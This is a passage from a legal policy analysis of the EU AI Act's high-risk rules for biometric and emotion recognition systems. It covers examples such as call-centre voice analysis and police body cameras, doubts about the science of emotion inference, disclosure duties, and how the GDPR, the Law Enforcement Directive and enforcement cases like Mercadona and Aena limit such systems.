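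The Commission overlooks another problem with its driver alarm example, in which the alarm also detects "sudden health issues". Illness is not an emotion, so point 1(c) does not apply, but health is one of the sensitive traits under point 1(b). If inferring disease from a patient's gait is high-risk, it is not obvious why inferring a stroke from a driver's face should be exempt. The alarm may be exempt because it reacts to an emergency and does not sort anyone into a group. It would be better for the Commission to give that reason in the final guidelines than to leave carmakers to guess.

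Call centres are the clearest commercial case. Software analyses the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices to measure satisfaction or to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human. The Commission treats this as high-risk even if the results serve only as statistics and the system does not know who is calling. According to vzbv, more than 10% of German call centres analyse customers' emotions in real time. It warns that a caller's mood could affect the prices and terms they get, and that staff will tend to follow whatever the software recommends. If the same software also analysed the employee's half of the call, it would fall under the workplace ban unless it served a medical or safety purpose. (Hungary's data protection authority penalised Budapest Bank for analysing customer calls in this way, but under the GDPR.)

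A smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood is high-risk even if nobody else sees the results. Heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* expected this example to cause discussion in the wearables industry, and it is the Commission's hardest one to defend. The wearer chose the watch and can take it off, and no employer or police officer acts on what it reports. The argument for treating it as high-risk is that people may trust it too much. vzbv warns that mental health apps, some of which use smartwatch data, can give wrong advice that looks authoritative or therapeutic. The obligations fall mainly on the manufacturer, because someone who uses a product privately is not a deployer under the Act.

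Concert cameras that screen the mood of an audience are also high-risk, because the system reads individual voices, faces and movements to reach its result. This applies even if the organiser is interested only in the crowd and sends guards to an area without singling anyone out. A device that measured only the overall noise level would presumably be outside point 1(c).

The risks are greatest with police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture". The Commission considers that they infer anger from gait, posture, movement and facial analysis. Arguably they also infer intention, because they are meant to predict whether someone will start a fight. An officer who gets a false warning may treat a frightened or disabled person as a threat, and the person's reaction may then seem to confirm the warning. The rule that two people must verify a match applies only to remote biometric identification,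 so it does not help here.

AI companions are the least settled case. The European Commission accepts that some might be intended to recognise emotions from voice or video calls, which would make them high-risk. (Paragraph 173 of the draft places them under point 1(b), evidently a mistake for point 1(c).) Companions that analyse only text fall outside this category, however well they infer a user's mood. vzbv wanted a firmer rule covering every chatbot that infers feelings from voice or video, because companies use such inferences to keep people engaged.

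Industry groups want the reverse. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups think the draft risks covering too many systems, including general-purpose AI. BSA, the software industry association, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that a provider's contract terms and acceptable use policy should count when authorities classify a general-purpose system. ACT, an association of small developers, asks the Commission in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) to look at a system's stated purpose, not what the underlying model could theoretically do.

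These general arguments matter for AI companions. A model that processes speech directly may respond to a sad voice even if nobody designed it to detect emotions. It would be excessive to call every such model an emotion recognition system, but reasonable to call it one if its maker advertises that it "understands how you feel".

### Whether the inference works

The Commission writes that "serious concerns exist about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability among their shortcomings, and notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

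Much of this criticism goes back to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed the research on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People scowled when angry and smiled when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably, and the same expression often accompanied different emotions or none. Barrett said then that people scowl less than 30% of the time when angry.

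Better cameras would not solve this. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are angry and 30 of those 100 scowl, while 90 of the other 900 scowl because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. (These numbers are assumed, apart from the rough 30% of angry people who scowl.) A system that detected scowls perfectly would flag 120 people, be wrong about three-quarters of them, and miss 70 of the 100 angry people.

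The review is now seven years old and concerned faces, so it leaves open how much software can learn from a voice, a heartbeat or several signals together. A system that also takes the situation into account might do better. But developers have no independent measure of what a person feels against which to check the results, so they usually rely on what people report about themselves or on how observers label a recording. Because observers can misjudge what a person feels, a system can match their labels almost every time and still be wrong.

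### The case for a full ban

EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation based in Washington, told the Dutch data protection authority that emotion recognition should be banned because it is both risky and ineffective. The authority was consulting on the ban at work and in education. Biometric Update's *EPIC emotion recognition tech violates EU fundamental rights* quotes EPIC's claim of a "complete lack of scientific evidence that these systems work". EPIC asked the authority to allow no exemptions, or else to interpret the medical and safety exemption narrowly.

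The broader case against classifying these systems as high-risk is that their inferences are unreliable, that compliance cannot fix an invalid measurement, and that regulation therefore gives the technology undeserved legitimacy.

EPIC overstates the unreliability, because Barrett and colleagues did find a link between expressions and emotions, though a weak and variable one. Some uses can also tolerate mistakes. Little harm follows if a call centre wrongly concludes that a customer is angry and transfers them to a human. In medicine, a clinical trial can test whether a tool helps patients even if nobody can verify each reading. But many of the more convincing medical tools infer a diagnosable illness rather than an emotion, so a ban on emotion recognition might not cover them. The evidence most strongly supports a ban where someone acts against a person because of a single reading, as with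 the police camera.

The claim that compliance cannot repair an invalid measurement depends on how assessors apply the Act's accuracy requirement. If a notified body accepts agreement with observers' labels as proof of accuracy, a provider could obtain certification for a system that does not measure what the provider advertises. If the notified body requires evidence that the system detects what people feel, many products would fail, and the high-risk rules would work much like a ban. Standards could settle this, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026. It covers providers' quality management, so it is of little help in judging whether an emotion detector works.

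A high-risk system that passes its assessment carries the CE marking, which a hospital or police force choosing a product may well take as a sign that the science is sound. The critics therefore have a point about the commercial effect of high-risk status, even though that status does not make a system lawful.

A full ban would need the same difficult definitions, since legislators would still have to distinguish drowsiness from boredom in a driver. It would give companies more reason to relabel their products to avoid it, and it would stop people from using mood trackers on themselves. A narrower ban covering police, border control and decisions about prices or access to services would address the worst uses and is easier to justify on current evidence.

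### The duty to inform people

Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to tell people when they are exposed to one. The European Commission confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty, which also covers systems already in use. Apart from the bans, it is the main duty specific to these systems under the AI Act until December 2027.

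The duty is wider than point 1(b) because it covers lawful biometric categorisation of any kind, including the age and gender estimation that the Commission excludes from the high-risk class. A feature that meets the ancillary exception falls outside the duty because it is not a biometric categorisation system. The Commission refers deployers to its guidelines on high-risk systems for what else counts as biometric categorisation, but those guidelines were still out for consultation when it adopted the transparency guidelines.

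Deployers must clearly inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. The Commission suggests a pop-up before a game starts, or a notice at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras estimate visitors' ages. The AI Act does not require deployers to explain why they use the system, although data protection law may. A notice gives people no right to refuse, so a visitor who objects to the cameras may have to miss the exhibition.

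The duty also applies to recorded material. A company that decides to analyse the emotions in last year's customer calls would presumably have to contact the callers first, because they were not told about the analysis at the time. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not the system affected them.

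Police do not have to inform people if the law permits them to use the system to detect, prevent or investigate crime, subject to appropriate safeguards. The other law enforcement exceptions in Article 50 require a law that explicitly authorises use without disclosure, but the Commission considers that general rules on police powers can be enough for this one. Someone whose posture a body camera has classed as aggressive may therefore never learn that software influenced how the officer treated them.

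## How data protection law limits the same systems

Point 1 lists its three classes of system only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law", and Recital 63 confirms that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. The AI Act provides no legal ground for processing personal data, apart from narrow exceptions such as the one for correcting bias. A provider can therefore pass the conformity assessment, put the CE marking on a face search system and sell it to a supermarket that data protection law bars from using it.

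EU data protection law is the main limit on these systems, and Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves it in force. (The European Commission's draft guidelines cite Article 2(9) for this, but that paragraph concerns consumer protection and product safety.) Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, whereas the GDPR mainly binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a face search system, the controller is usually the shop or airport that deploys it.

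### The test under the GDPR

A controller has to satisfy four requirements before it uses a biometric system:

1. It needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent, a legal obligation, or a legitimate interest that the interests of the people affected do not override.
2. If the system processes special-category data, the sensitive data listed in Article 9(1), the controller also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2).
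3. The processing must be necessary, so the controller may not use biometrics if a less intrusive method would work about as well.
4. If the processing is likely to create a high risk, the controller must carry out an impact assessment under Article 35 before it starts. If it cannot bring the risk down, it must consult the data protection authority.

Article 9(2) of the GDPR is the hardest requirement to meet for anyone who scans passers-by. Legitimate interest, the usual legal basis for ordinary security cameras, is not among its exceptions. Consent must be explicit and freely given, and walking past a sign does not meet that standard. A controller can rely on substantial public interest only if EU or national law allows the processing and sets safeguards.

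### Strict necessity for the police

Police and criminal justice authorities follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive (LED, Directive (EU) 2016/680). Article 10 lets them process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and they apply appropriate safeguards. Normally, a law must also authorise the processing.

The Court of Justice explained strict necessity in January 2023, in a Bulgarian case (C-205/21). Police wanted to photograph and fingerprint a woman accused of taking part in a tax fraud ring, and to take a DNA sample, but she refused. Bulgarian law provided for collecting these data from everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. The Court held that Article 10 rules out such systematic collection unless the law requires the police to show that it is strictly necessary for a specific objective and that no less intrusive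 measure would do. An accusation alone does not establish strict necessity, and the seriousness of the offence matters. In a second judgment in the same dispute, in November 2024 (C-80/23), the Court added that a judge cannot make this assessment in place of the police.

Comparing a face with a police register is also processing of biometric data, so each search should have to meet the same test, although neither judgment concerned face recognition. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has considered a case closer to point 1. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Moscow police used facial recognition to find a man who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a protester. The court held that using the technology against a peaceful demonstrator for an administrative offence violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

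This case law matters for laws such as Hungary's, which let police use facial recognition for petty offences. Recital 38 gives the AI Act's rules priority over Article 10 of the LED when police use live biometric identification in public places. The Act bans that use, with exceptions that apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing them. The LED still applies in full to recorded footage. Someone whom police identify from footage of a banned march can therefore argue that the search was not strictly necessary, even before Article 26(10) of the AI Act applies.

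Bystanders also have rights under the LED. Calvi, Casiraghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contribution to "targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk"*, a submission from the d.pia.lab at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, that anyone whose data the police process may ask for access to it or for its erasure, unless the police restrict these rights to protect an investigation. People who do not know that a camera scanned them are unlikely to make such a request.

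### Two definitions of biometric data

The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) treat data as biometric only if they "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person, a condition that the AI Act omits. Article 9(1) of the GDPR protects biometric data as a special category only when the controller processes them to identify someone uniquely. According to recital 51, this purpose includes authentication, the GDPR's word for verification.

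The two laws therefore treat the same uses differently:

| Use | High-risk under point 1? | Special-category data under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a crowd for faces on a list | Yes | Yes |
| Unlocking a phone with a face | No | Yes, where the GDPR applies |
| Analysing emotions in a caller's voice | Yes | Usually not, unless it also identifies the caller or reveals their health |
| Estimating age from a face | No | Usually not |

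(The GDPR may not apply to a phone whose owner uses it privately and whose face template never leaves the device.)

Calvi and colleagues asked the Commission whether EU law now contains two conflicting definitions, and whether treating authentication differently leads to inconsistent protection. They also asked whether the AI Act's definition should override the Law Enforcement Directive's when police use biometrics.

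The European Commission answers only part of this in its draft. It explains that the AI Act's definition is deliberately broader because the Act also covers systems that do not identify anyone, and it cites Recital 14. The recital only partly supports this. It mentions categorisation and emotion recognition as uses of biometric data, but it begins by requiring the term to be interpreted in the light of the definitions in the GDPR and the LED. The Commission's reading must still be right, because under the narrower definition a system that could detect a caller's mood but not tell one caller from another would use no biometric data, and point 1(c) would not cover it.

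The draft does not take up the other two questions. The conflict with the LED looks smaller than Calvi and colleagues suggest, because each definition applies only within its own law. The AI Act takes priority only for live police searches against a database, which meet both definitions anyway. Authentication does receive uneven protection, but with reason, since a stolen face template cannot be replaced like a password. That is a serious data protection risk even if the match is accurate and the person wanted it.

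The gap in protection is more worrying for emotion analysis, because Article 9 of the GDPR does not usually cover the people analysed and most of the AI Act's duties for these systems do not apply until December 2027.

### Three fines and an opinion on airports

In 2020 the supermarket chain Mercadona installed face recognition in several dozen Spanish shops to spot people whom courts had banned from its premises. The cameras compared everyone who came in, including children, with a list of those people. In July 2021 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the company €3.15 million, then reduced the fine to €2.52 million because it paid voluntarily.

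Mercadona argued that it was enforcing court orders and could rely on the exception for legal claims. The AEPD disagreed, because an order against one convicted person cannot justify scanning every customer, and no law gave Mercadona a public interest ground. The AEPD also found the system disproportionate and the impact assessment inadequate. The system deleted other customers' faces almost at once, but comparing a face with a list already counts as processing.

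National law can affect whether data protection law allows a biometric system. In 2019 Denmark's data protection authority allowed the football club Brøndby to scan spectators at its stadium for banned fans, under a Danish rule that lets the authority authorise processing in the substantial public interest. The Commission places this kind of biometric gate outside point 1(a), so whether a club may use one depends largely on data protection law and may differ between member states.

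The GDPR can limit emotion analysis, as the Budapest Bank case shows. The bank's software analysed recorded customer calls for signs of emotion, and staff used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000. The bank had relied on its legitimate interests without properly weighing them against its customers' rights, had not told callers about the analysis, and had given them no effective way to object. In its own impact assessment, it had identified a high risk but proposed no real means of reducing it. The authority did not need to rely on Article 9, which covers special categories of personal data.

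This suggests that the ordinary GDPR rules have some force even where biometric data fall outside the special categories. But a more careful company could fix several of these failings. The decision does not establish that a call centre with honest notices and a working right to object would also break the law.

The largest of the three fines concerned a system that point 1 probably does not cover. Aena, which runs Spain's main airports, let passengers who had registered their faces board without showing documents. In November 2025 the AEPD fined it just over €10 million for failing to carry out a valid impact assessment, and suspended the processing. Aena said it would appeal. On the Commission's reading, this was not *remote* identification, because the passengers had volunteered and stepped up to a camera. But Aena compared each face with a central database, and the AEPD found that it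 had not shown why a less intrusive design would not have been enough.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, had already examined such designs in Opinion 11/2024, at the request of the French authority. It compared four ways of storing the templates of passengers who sign up for face recognition:

- Passengers keep the template on their own device. The EDPB considered this compatible in principle with the GDPR's rules on storage, security and data protection by design.
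- The airport stores the template in encrypted form, and only the passenger holds the key. This too can be compatible with the right safeguards.
- The airport operator stores the templates centrally and controls them. This is not compatible.
- An airline or its supplier stores them in the cloud and controls them. This is not compatible either.

The two acceptable designs perform one-to-one verification, while the two unacceptable ones search a list. However, the EDPB noted that EU law does not uniformly require a check that the name on a boarding pass matches the passenger's identity document. Where the check is not required, it said, an airport should not introduce a biometric one.

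The Commission's draft defines verification in almost the same way, since it covers checks against an encrypted database if only the person being checked holds the key. But the draft also gives the example of a power plant gate that searches a list, and a company that copied it could stay outside point 1 while storing biometric data in a way the EDPB rejected for airports.

### Whether listing a practice legitimises it

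Civil-society groups have argued that putting a practice on the high-risk list makes it look acceptable when legislators should have banned it. A related argument, already being made by 2022, was that the AI Act could displace stricter national rules. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, had made this argument. The Act fully harmonises the rules it covers, so a member state that restricts the use of AI more tightly might be obstructing the single market.

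The final text gives this argument some support. According to recital 1, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. The European Commission adds that high-risk classification has a uniform effect throughout the Union. Recital 63 preserves only national law that is "compatible with Union law", so it does not settle a dispute about whether a national ban is compatible.

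The Act explicitly lets member states pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification (RBI), both live and on recorded footage. A company could cite this to challenge a national ban on emotion recognition, arguing that legislators would have included a similar permission for emotion recognition if they had wanted to.

Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets member states add conditions for processing biometric data. This clearly covers face search but may not cover emotion analysis, because the GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. Point 1 itself gives stronger support for national restrictions, since it refers to national law for all three classes of system. Recital 63 also mentions laws on systems that detect people's emotional state as an example of rules that continue to apply. A national ban on emotion recognition in shops would therefore probably remain valid,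 though a provider with money at stake might well challenge it in court.

The claim that listing a practice normalises it is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what buyers believe rather than what the law permits. The Commission writes that the high-risk approach "promotes trust and AI uptake in sensitive areas", which is close to what the critics fear. A shop manager could easily mistake the CE marking for permission to use the system.

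Listing a system in Annex III produces evidence that data protection authorities can use. Under Article 26(9), deployers of high-risk systems must use the provider's information when they carry out their data protection impact assessment. According to Recital 39, national data protection authorities have already prohibited some uses of remote biometric identification outside law enforcement. The Act gives them no reason to stop, but whether they continue will depend on their budgets and their willingness to act against large companies.

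### Joint guidelines and the proposed GDPR amendment

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In an opinion on the Omnibus on AI, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, expected them during 2026. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that a draft would come out for consultation within months. In June, Roccia still expected a first draft soon and a final version possibly by the end of the year, according to *A view from Brussels*. No draft appears to have come out by early December, so a final version in 2026 now looks unlikely.

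According to Roccia, an EDPB official told a conference that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. The guidelines may also let deployers combine the impact assessments under the AI Act and the GDPR in one document. But deployers of biometric systems also need to know which kinds of gate count as verification and when Article 9 of the GDPR applies to emotion analysis.

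In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus, which would add an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR for biometric verification under the person's sole control. The exception resembles the two designs the EDPB accepted for airports. The EDPB and the EDPS welcomed it, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. However, they wanted a recital requiring less intrusive methods where reasonable, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

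France was more critical. Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026) quotes France's warning that "any data controller could introduce biometric procedures simply because the technology is available". The objection has some force, because letting people control their own template protects it from theft but does not stop a gym or a school from making face scans the normal way to enter. A later text from the Cypriot presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, partly addressed the objection. It allowed such verification only where necessary and proportionate, with appropriate safeguards, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

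The Council agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the position keeps the exception for biometric verification and adds safeguards. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. Negotiations on the final text cannot start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

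The Council also rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. This matters for point 1 because the AI Act uses the same definition and counts only personal data as biometric data. If a company could argue that face templates without names were not personal data when it held them, it might escape both the GDPR and the AI Act. Parliament could still revive the plan. The verification exception is a much smaller change, and it would not have helped Aena or Mercadona because both searched databases they controlled.
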